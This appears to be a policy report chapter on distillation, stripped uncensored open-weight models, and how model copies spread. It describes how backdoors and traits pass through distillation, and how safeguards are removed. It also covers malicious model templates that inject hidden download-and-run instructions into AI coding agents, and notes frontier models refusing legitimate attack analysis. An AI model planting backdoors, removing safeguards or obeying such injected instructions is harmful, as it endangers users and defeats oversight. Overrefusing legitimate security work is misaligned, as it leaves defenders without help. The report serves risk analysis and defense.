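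*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with teachers deliberately trained to give harmful advice. Students picked up the tendency through harmless prompts, and more strongly when they learned from the teacher's probabilities than from its text. They picked it up even when they wrote all the text themselves. Training a student on a well-behaved teacher could also undo the harmful tendency.

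Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to LoRA, the fine-tuning method described earlier, because it vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended heavily on the wording around a request. One student model that had acquired a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when given the same standard instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% without them. Tang and colleagues later produced the effect in a small model while training all its weights, so LoRA is not necessary.

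The effect is much weaker between unrelated models. When Tang and colleagues used the same model as teacher and student, 97% of students developed a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any student in the comparison group, with a typical increase of 35 percentage points. When the teacher and student had different model designs, 14% of students did so, with a typical increase of 2.5 points. Dubiński and colleagues found no meaningful transfer of letter counting from a Qwen model to one of Nvidia's Nemotron models. One possible explanation, from *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), is that the internal change behind a trait is partly specific to the model that has it.

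A company that trains its own model on text from Claude or ChatGPT therefore has little reason to expect its model to pick up hidden traits. The risk is greater when both models derive from the same open-weight model. Someone could distill one altered version of Qwen into another and pass on a backdoor that inspecting the training text would not reveal. Dubiński and colleagues caution that their tests were artificial and do not establish how much this matters in commercial training.

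### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled their models without permission. Google's case involved 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. In a disclosure quoted by Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had used third-party services to hide their access.

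Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In February it accused three Chinese companies of using a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it told US senators that Alibaba had used another 25,000 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September it was accusing seven Chinese labs. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the size of the Alibaba operation that Anthropic described at that point.

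| Disclosed | Company accused | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | nearly 29 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | 151 million |

If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, the largest operation would have yielded about 151 billion tokens. That is about 1% of the 15 trillion pretraining tokens in the previous section's example, but about 3,000 times its 50 million fine-tuning tokens. Distillation on this scale could therefore supply a very large share of the training that follows pretraining, though it could not replace pretraining itself.

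Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through IP addresses, payment patterns and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These details make the accusations more credible, although outsiders cannot check the records and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

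In September the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy, and called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

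Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But R1 came out in January 2025, and neither GPT-5 nor Claude Sonnet 4.5 was available until the second half of 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models. Their list of models that Moonshot distilled also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download. These problems are a reason to be cautious about the claims about particular models, though they don't refute the main accusation.

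China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day as groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes a spokesperson who called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use and accused Washington of a double standard. According to AsiaOne, Chinese officials said privately at talks in Chengdu in July that they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete commitments.

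Both governments accept that distillation is a normal technique and that Chinese developers use it. They disagree about whether using it on a competitor's model is theft and how much it has helped Chinese companies. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

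The number of exchanges measures how much data a company collected, not how much its model improved. To measure the improvement, someone would have to train the same model with and without the distilled data and compare the results. The Chinese developers are best placed to do this, but they have little incentive to publish what they find. The public evidence supports the view that several companies distilled American models on a large scale, but it is too limited to show that this was the main cause of their progress.

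### Why the usual controls miss distillation

Developers' two main controls on a dangerous model are guarding its weights and testing it before release. Guarding the weights does not prevent distillation, because someone distilling the model takes only the kind of answers the service gives any customer. Most of the requests also look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

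The teacher's developer cannot test the student before release or decide how it is released, because the student is another company's new model. The student's developer may have no safety framework, or one with different thresholds. If the teacher's developer released its model only because filters and monitoring made the risk acceptable, that judgment does not apply to a student that has similar skills but lacks those protections.

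Rules that apply only to the most powerful models, like most of the 2023 White House commitments, may also not cover a student model that is nearly as capable as its teacher.

People may also use student models in ways that the teacher's developer would not have allowed. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found military researchers training defense systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

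### Terms of use and account checks

OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict doing so without permission. Each company can close accounts that violate its terms. But distillation is not in itself illegal, and a contract is hard to enforce against a foreign company that gained access through a reseller.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies it accused used proxy services that resell access from networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

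Limits on individual accounts don't help much, because the average use per account is not unusual. Alibaba's alleged 29 million exchanges from April to June averaged about 1,160 per account, or roughly 15 a day, and a busy programmer might easily use Claude that much. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as coordinated timing and shared payment methods, and exchanges information with other developers and cloud companies. It has also tightened identity checks for the educational, research and startup accounts that proxy services exploited most often.

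This has worked to some extent. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. However, the operations Anthropic disclosed grew from 13 million exchanges in February to 151 million in September. Better detection may explain some of that growth, but it still suggests that bans had not made large-scale distillation impractical.

Distillers can also make their traffic look more natural. ClawBeat reports that the labs accused in September had fed Claude real conversations between users and the labs' own models, secretly passed customers' requests on to it, and bought transcripts from resellers. A lab that buys transcripts doesn't need an account. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) is therefore pessimistic about stopping distillation.

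### Hiding or altering the teacher's reasoning

A developer can also make some kinds of transfer much harder by withholding the model's output probabilities. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' tests, a teacher model learned to predict the outputs of a randomly generated neural network, and a student model then trained on the teacher's writing about unrelated things. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs when it had the teacher's probabilities, but none when it had only the text. Withholding probabilities is a much weaker defense for ordinary skills that appear openly in the text, as the Shanghai project shows.

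Written-out reasoning is especially useful to a distiller because the student model can learn a method from it as well as an answer. Some developers show users only a summary of the reasoning. According to *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025), users then lose a good deal of information because they can no longer follow how the model reached its answer. Distillers also try to recover the reasoning. Anthropic says that DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to them, and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

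Researchers have looked for ways to leave reasoning visible but make it less useful for training. An early method, Antidistillation Sampling, changes the teacher's word choices to raise the loss of students trained on them. Another, DOGe, retrains the teacher's last layer to produce misleading text. Both also make the text worse for human readers. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes nonsensical words and endless repetition from Antidistillation Sampling, and abrupt changes of topic from DOGe.

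Newer methods are designed to do less damage to the teacher's output. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) edits the teacher's reasoning after the teacher has produced its answer, so the answer stays as accurate as before. *Hiding in Plain Sight* alters only the sentences that matter most to the result. In its tests on several datasets and pairs of models, students learned less and the text stayed coherent.

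Defenders can't use these methods on the answers, because paying customers need those to be correct. A distiller can still train a student model on the answers without the reasoning, or use them to score the student's own attempts in reinforcement learning.

The US agencies recommend altering responses only for suspected distillers, which would not affect most customers. But this depends on detecting distillers, which proxy networks are built to prevent, and any customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why. The agencies also report that Chinese companies already check the quality of the responses they collect to spot such countermeasures.

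Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, has argued that distilled abilities may not hold up over time as defenses improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Better defenses could leave a company that depends on distillation further behind with each new generation of models, but existing student models would keep the abilities they have already learned.

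## How copies and altered versions spread

Distilling a model means training a new one, but anyone can copy an open-weight model by downloading it. The copy a person runs has often been redistributed by several other people, any of whom may have changed it.

### From the developer's upload to a private machine

A developer usually publishes weights on Hugging Face. More than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models, according to Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. Other users download the weights and make derivatives. Some fine-tune the model. Others merge two models by averaging their weights, which takes no training:

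merged weights = a × (weights of model A) + (1 − a) × (weights of model B)

Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each parent model contributes. This simple method needs two models of the same design and works best when both descend from the same original.

Next, somebody usually compresses the result. Developers often publish each weight as a 16-bit number, so a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes. Rounding each weight to 4 bits, a form of quantization, reduces quality somewhat but shrinks the model to about 4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) describes a new layer of intermediaries who specialize in compressing and adapting other people's models. Finally, a program such as Ollama downloads a compressed model with one command and runs it on the user's machine.

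10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) traced this chain for models whose safeguards people had removed on purpose. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, it found 3,471 altered models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies of them, or about 2.4 copies per model. But one account's 192 models led to roughly 1,800 of those copies, more than nine each. Without that account, the average falls to about 1.9.

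Most accounts that strip models do not also compress them. At least 1,055 accounts published original stripped models and at least 1,011 published compressed copies, but only 24% of the first group did both. The accounts that make compressed copies work from whatever models are public, and some accept requests. Three accounts made 52% of all the copies.

### Why one skilled modifier is enough

Removing refusals is cheap, as Qi and colleagues showed, but it used to take some expertise. Only one person needs that expertise, because everyone who downloads the altered model gets one that already complies. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert quoted in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's refusals themselves, but he considers it different to offer such models to everybody. Ready-made versions most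 help people who have a harmful purpose but could not have altered a model on their own.

Modifying a model also takes less skill now. Stripping one required a working knowledge of its internals until November 2025, when a free tool reduced the job to a single command. 10a Labs found that new stripped originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338, and the accounts making them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

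This extra supply does not seem to have driven use. On GitHub, where programmers share code, people created about 30 applications a month around stripped models in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The increase sped up in mid-2025, months before the new tool appeared and at about the time Ollama's library of ready-to-run models matured. The instructions for 43% of these applications mention Ollama, while only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. A single family of altered models that Ollama offers by default powers 30% of the applications. Better models and growing interest in AI could explain part of the rise, but the timing suggests that easy installation matters more than the number of versions. If so, a platform can reduce casual use by making stripped models harder to install, even though it cannot eliminate them.

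Some people can use altered models without installing anything. 10a Labs found 110 applications that mention the messaging service Telegram, where a stripped model can run as a chatbot. Venice.ai, a commercial service, sells access to an uncensored model for $0.20 per million input tokens. It also commissioned an altered version of a model developed by the French company Mistral, and volunteers then published 73 repackaged copies of that version. Unlike the hosted service, those copies have no operator who could shut them down.

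### How many stripped versions there are

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to Stokel-Walker. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), which studied the use of such models in cybercrime, reported an earlier and larger count. 10a Labs also cites a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj.

| Count | Date | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
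| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | to March 2025 | Uncensored language models | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj, cited by 10a Labs | 2025 | Uncensored models | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | to March 2026 | Altered originals, compressed copies and merged models | 12,182 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models carrying certain tags | over 6,500 |

The lower figure for July 2026 does not mean that the number fell, because a count of tags misses models whose uploaders used other words. 10a Labs searched for dozens of terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and had an AI model sort the results. All of these counts treat two compressed copies of one model as two models. By any of these counts, stripped versions make up less than 1% of what is on Hugging Face today.

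Downloads are concentrated in a few models. The 11,598 models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total, but fewer than 8% of them had passed 10,000. The tenth most popular had 2.56 million, so the top ten account for at least 14% of the total. For comparison, *The ATOM Report* (2026) counted over 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 prominent open models up to March 2026. A Hugging Face listing from June 2026 gave 2.77 million downloads for one stripped version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6, without stating the period. Download counts don't measure the number of users, because automated systems may download the same file repeatedly and one downloaded copy can serve many people.

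The number of versions is also a poor guide to danger. About 41% of the repositories that 10a Labs found hold small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Dombrowski and colleagues found that larger models become much more dangerous when stripped. One stripped copy of a leading model could be more dangerous than thousands of stripped small models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that by November 2026 several people had published stripped versions of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that can build complete cyberattacks without human help.

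Modifiers work with whatever good models are available. In early 2024, 1% of new repositories in 10a Labs' data were based on Chinese models. By the second quarter of 2025 the share was 55%, and it has since stayed near half. 10a Labs attributes the change to the wide use of Alibaba's Qwen models and found little sign that modifiers prefer Chinese models. Stripped models will therefore probably keep getting more capable as open-weight models in general improve.

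### What the tags reveal about misuse

A tag such as "uncensored" records what an uploader claims to have done to a model, and the claim may be exaggerated. In Sokhansanj's survey, such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so they still turned down about a quarter. The tag also doesn't show who downloads the model or why.

Applications are better evidence, because their code and descriptions often show what they are for. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub and classed 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Explicitly malicious means that the makers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware, or producing content that exploits the lack of safeguards, so the category covers more than crime. The most common type was a general chatbot, at 37%, followed by cybersecurity tools and document processing at 16% each. An AI model did the sorting,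 and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgments. Serious criminals also have good reason not to publish their code. All the applications together had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, or roughly seven each, so many probably have few users.

People who defend stripped models point out that refusals interfere with legitimate work. In July 2026 an attacker used AI agents to break into Hugging Face. When the company asked commercial frontier models to help analyze the records of the attack, their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used an earlier Chinese open-weight model instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Nobody had stripped that model, so the case is better evidence for loosening refusals than for removing them entirely. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told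 Stokel-Walker that stripping "turns a model into an answering machine" and implies nothing about how people will use it. Other users want sexual role-play or fiction, the purpose of 92 of the applications that 10a Labs found.

Most demand may well be legitimate, but the figures don't establish this, because an ambiguous application isn't necessarily harmless. The most alarming predictions have not visibly come true. According to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6, 2026, more than a month after its weights became public (cited in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This is weak reassurance, because investigators often can't tell which model an attacker ran on a private machine. Even if nearly all users are honest, a few dishonest ones could do a great deal of damage with a capable enough model.

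### Hugging Face's policy and removals

Hugging Face's content policy bans content designed to disrupt systems or gain unauthorized access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*. The company can take content down and suspend accounts, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. ConductAtlas notes elsewhere that the company also reserves the right to moderate material outside the listed categories. The ban on hacking tools depends on what a model is designed for, so the maker of a model that answers every request, including requests for malware, can say that it was never designed to produce malware.

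In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still had two other models on the site. One was another GLM-5.3 with its safeguards stripped, which refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. The other was an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1, a leading open-weight model from Moonshot. A policy based only on stated purpose would not explain these decisions, because other models openly marketed for attacks also stayed up, including one whose makers claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not explain why it treated the models differently.

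Hugging Face enforced its policy unevenly before this. In December 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models for making pornographic images of female celebrities, which the policy clearly forbids. Hugging Face has described models as unusually hard to moderate because they change quickly and can produce many kinds of content (Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*). That is a fair point about general-purpose models, but it hardly excuses leaving up a model when a forbidden use is clear from its file name.

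Models removed from one site may also reappear on another. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, changed its rules and deleted at least 50,000 models made to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. That is only about a tenth of the deleted models, so removal probably made many of the others harder to find.

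10a Labs argues that a platform would achieve more by acting on the few accounts that make most of the compressed copies than by pursuing over a thousand modifiers. One of the three largest of these accounts, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs says the account's files remain in other people's copies but does not say how many. Since much of the compression is automated, other accounts could also take over the work.

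Nvidia may soon make these decisions, since it agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang promised that the site would remain open to every model builder and said that Nvidia could help improve its safety and its evaluation of models. The announcement does not mention stripped versions. Nvidia has reasons both to allow them and to restrict them. It gains from the wide use of open models, since many people run them on its chips, but it is also much larger than Hugging Face and has more to lose from a scandal, and it signed the White House's accord on AI safety that same month. In mid-November, thousands of stripped models were still on the site.

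### Flaws that nobody can fix everywhere

If the developer of an open-weight model publishes a corrected version, every derivative made from the old weights keeps the flaw until somebody rebuilds it. For a compressed, fine-tuned model, rebuilding could mean repeating the fine-tuning on the new weights, compressing the result and persuading users to download the new version. The person who made the derivative may have lost interest by then. In 10a Labs' data, 61% of the accounts that stripped models published only one.

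Some repairs, such as Han and Takahashi's correction for weakened refusals, need no retraining. But each person with a copy has to learn about the correction and choose to apply it, and people who wanted the refusals gone won't apply it.

Long chains of modification also make it harder to work out who introduced a problem. Casper and colleagues point out that open models are often modified many times, in different countries, and that a single participant can insert a backdoor that passes to everyone who builds on that version.

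### Malware in re-uploaded models

A model file can also contain malware. On November 26, 2026, a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, uploaded by two actors and downloaded 2,428 times in total (Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). The number of victims may be lower than the title claims, because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and not everyone who downloaded a file will have set off the malware.

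The larger campaign used two uncensored models. The attacker hid a program for controlling Windows computers in a part of the file that model software never reads. Later the attacker changed the template, a short piece of code that prepares each conversation for the model, so that the model's replies would include a command for the user to run, which would start the hidden program. The second attacker's templates targeted AI coding agents. When a user typed a certain phrase, the template inserted an instruction, not shown in the chat window, to download and run a script.

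Five out of 3.27 million is a tiny share, but Düzgün looked only for particular tricks in one popular file format. Attackers have used other formats before. Around 20% of the models flagged in an earlier investigation opened a connection that could let an outsider control the user's computer, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, although many of the flagged files may have been the work of security researchers. Hugging Face has files scanned for malicious code in partnership with the security company Protect AI (eSafety's *Hugging Face*), but a backdoor trained into the weights, such as those that Dubiński and colleagues passed from one model to another, contains no hidden program for a file scanner to find.

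People who look for stripped models are especially exposed to this risk. The original developer does not offer such a version, so they have to trust a stranger's upload.

### Fingerprints and watermarks

The simplest fingerprint of a model is a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Identical files have identical hashes, so a platform can use hashes to block exact copies of a file it has removed. This doesn't work for altered versions, because changing a single weight produces a different hash and compressing the model changes nearly all of the file.

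Researchers can instead compare the models' weights. If two models' weights are more alike than separate training would produce, one model probably descends from the other or they share an ancestor. Casper and colleagues report that such methods can reconstruct family trees, but mapping all of Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons, and users upload perhaps thousands of new models every day. The methods have trouble with merged models, which have several parents, and most do not work for distilled models, whose weights may have nothing in common with the teacher's. People can also deliberately disguise a model's origin.

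A watermark is a mark that the developer deliberately adds. Some watermarks subtly alter the model's choice of words as it writes, but they depend on software that a user can switch off. More durable ones are built into the weights, either as an unusual behavior triggered by a secret prompt or as a faint pattern in the numbers. As a model spreads, people often fine-tune, merge or quantize it, and these changes can make watermarks undetectable.

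A third approach, proof of training, would let a developer prove cryptographically how it trained a model, for instance that it left out certain data. This still takes far too much computation for large models.

All these tools help people identify a model they can examine. They don't stop anyone from using it, and an outsider can't examine a model on a private machine. Developers also seem to make little use of these tools. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025 and found no mention of provenance tools, though some developers may use them without saying so.

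### Licenses, gates and leaks

A license can forbid harmful uses. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that in 2023 all ten leading developers it examined published lists of permitted and prohibited uses, but disclosed little about how they applied them. An anonymous uploader has much less reason to comply than a company with a reputation and assets, and a developer can't enforce its terms against someone it can't identify. Many licenses don't restrict use. The one for GLM-5.3 is close to the MIT license, which lets anyone alter and redistribute the work, except for one clause that applies above $10 billion (noze's *GLM-5.3*).

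A gated download requires people to accept conditions, and sometimes to give their names and wait for approval, before they get the weights. This discourages casual users and gives the developer a list of recipients. Once a recipient shares the weights, however, other people can get them without going through the developer.

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to approved researchers for noncommercial use. About a week later, someone on the forum 4chan posted a link to a torrent of the weights, which let users download the files from one another. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not remove those on private machines. Within weeks, volunteers had written software that ran a compressed version of LLaMA on a laptop. In July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download under a license that allowed most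 commercial uses.

A leak of a closed frontier model today could be more serious than a planned open release, because the closed model's developer may never have tested what people could do with the weights.

Torrents also let people share models without a central host, and some developers are now building this kind of sharing into AI software. AI-Radar's *Noema Atlas* describes a network presented in June 2026 that passes weights directly between users' machines. The network's makers were responding to fears that a government might order sites to restrict some models, such as Chinese ones. If many people adopt networks like this, removing a model from Hugging Face will have much less effect on who can get it.

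## Measuring the risk a release adds

A developer can't recall published weights, so it has to estimate the marginal risk of a release beforehand. The estimate depends as much on what people can already do with other models and tools as on the new model.

### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Marginal risk is the difference between two situations:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

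The second term is the baseline. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, applied the idea to deliberate misuse of open-weight models and set out six steps for estimating it. One of their two worked examples is fake sexual images of real people:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it is individuals or online groups who make images of public figures or people they know.
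2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and a Telegram bot running older AI techniques had already produced more than 100,000 such images of women.
3. Describe the existing defenses. Social media platforms can take images down, and a nonprofit coordinates removals across sites.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. People were fine-tuning open image models to depict a particular person, after which anyone could use the result without skill, and there were documented victims.
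5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is not feasible, but platforms can act against versions that people build for this purpose.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models have robust safeguards, people will go on misusing the old ones.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case. In their other example, automated searching for software flaws, they judged the added risk low because attackers already had tools for it, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improvements in models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defense.

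That judgment was reasonable in February 2024 but is now out of date. According to *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 has since turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Estimates of marginal risk have to be redone as models and defenses change.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of them incomplete. They said those six studies were insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong. An incomplete study also can't show that the added risk is small.

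The six steps are not enough to decide whether to release a model. They leave out the benefits of releasing it and the downsides of withholding it, and they cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. Kapoor and colleagues also exclude scenarios in which AI systems take control from people.

### A baseline that moves

The result depends heavily on the baseline. An open model that is only as capable as a rival's closed model can still add a good deal of risk, because its users avoid the rival's monitoring. But if another company has already published the weights of an equally capable model, the release seems to add almost no risk.

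Developers of open models tend to compare theirs with other open models, and this has a weakness. Suppose ten releases follow one another, and each adds 5% to the risk that existed just before it:

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

If ten developers each release a model that adds 5% to the existing risk, total risk rises by 63%. A rule that permits any release adding less than 10% would allow all ten. After 15 such releases, the risk would have more than doubled.

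Simultaneous releases make the problem worse. If two developers release equally dangerous models in the same week, the two releases together add all of the danger, but each developer can truthfully argue that withholding its own model would change nothing because the other will be available anyway.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) warns that small increases in risk can compound into a substantial rise in the total, even when the marginal risk of each release appears acceptable. The report also considers marginal risk hard to estimate, because a model's effect depends on how people use it after release.

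A fixed baseline, such as the models available on a certain date, would show the accumulated increase. But it would overstate what the tenth developer in the example could prevent by withholding its release, which accounts for only about 8 of the 63 percentage points. Marginal risk is the right measure of what one developer can prevent. It can't show whether the total has become unacceptable, so a developer also needs an absolute limit, a level of dangerous ability above which it won't publish weights whatever others have done.

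### How far open models trail closed ones

Several groups have measured how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days open-weight models took to reach scores closed models had already achieved. By this measure, the leading open model was about three months behind in December 2026. The lag is longer in hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity ability and found that the best open model in October matched the best closed models' score from six to seven months earlier.

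Other measurements help explain the difference. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the institute's hacking tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Epoch AI also has a general index that combines many benchmarks.

| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
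|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, on average | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, on average | 4 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | about 4.4 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |
| AISI | most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
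| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

One reason for the spread is that open models lag further behind closed ones on long tasks than on short ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short exercises that each test one hacking skill. But it only matched a model released nearly seven months earlier on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the simulation result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

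The measured lag of open models also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. This is probably because developers train on public questions or similar ones, deliberately or not. Estimates based mainly on public benchmarks may therefore understate the lag.

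Any single estimate of the lag also depends on when it is made. The lag grows every time a closed developer releases a better model and shrinks when a strong open one appears, so it will look small in the week after a big open release.

A lag in months is also different from a gap in ability. Mozilla found that the best closed model could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open one, and that this length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models. The lag follows from those two numbers:

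lag = doubling time × log₂(ratio) = 5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

If closed models improved twice as fast, the same 4.4-month lag would mean they could complete tasks about three times as long as open models could. AISI observed some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It cautions that its lag figures are based on comparisons with earlier models and do not predict when open models will match those two.

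### What a lag buys defenders

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. While a hacking ability exists only in closed models, their developers can monitor its use and give defenders access. A software company can use that time to find and fix flaws in its products before anyone can run an equally capable model without safeguards.

The time helps only those who can use it. To benefit, the company needs access to the closed model, and its customers need to install the fixes. A hospital that depends on software nobody maintains gains little from an extra six months. Defenses against biological attack, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, may need new laws and international agreement, which take much longer than a software update. None of the lags in the table measures biological ability, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other fields.

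When an ability reaches open models, it may also become cheaper to use. At list prices, a full-length run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with either of two closed models from Anthropic, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far in the attack, so its cost is not for the same result. But on short tasks that it and the closed model it most resembled always solved, DeepSeek's model cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for the closed model. A cheaper model may make an attacker more dangerous even if it is no more skilled, because the attacker can make many more attempts for the same money.

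### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* argues that a worst-case fine-tuning test is a crucial step before an open release. OpenAI ran such a test in 2025 for gpt-oss-120b, one of its first two open-weight language models since 2019.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system, which few outsiders could match.

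They first removed the model's refusals. The resulting model almost never refused unsafe requests and kept its general ability, consistent with the research on the safety gap. They then made two specialized versions. For biology, they trained the model to do research with a web browser and gave it expert material, including laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

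OpenAI wanted to know whether either version would reach "High", a capability threshold in its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had begun treating a closed product, ChatGPT agent, as High in July 2025. The framework also covers AI that speeds up AI development, but Wallace and colleagues did not train gpt-oss for that because it was far from the threshold.

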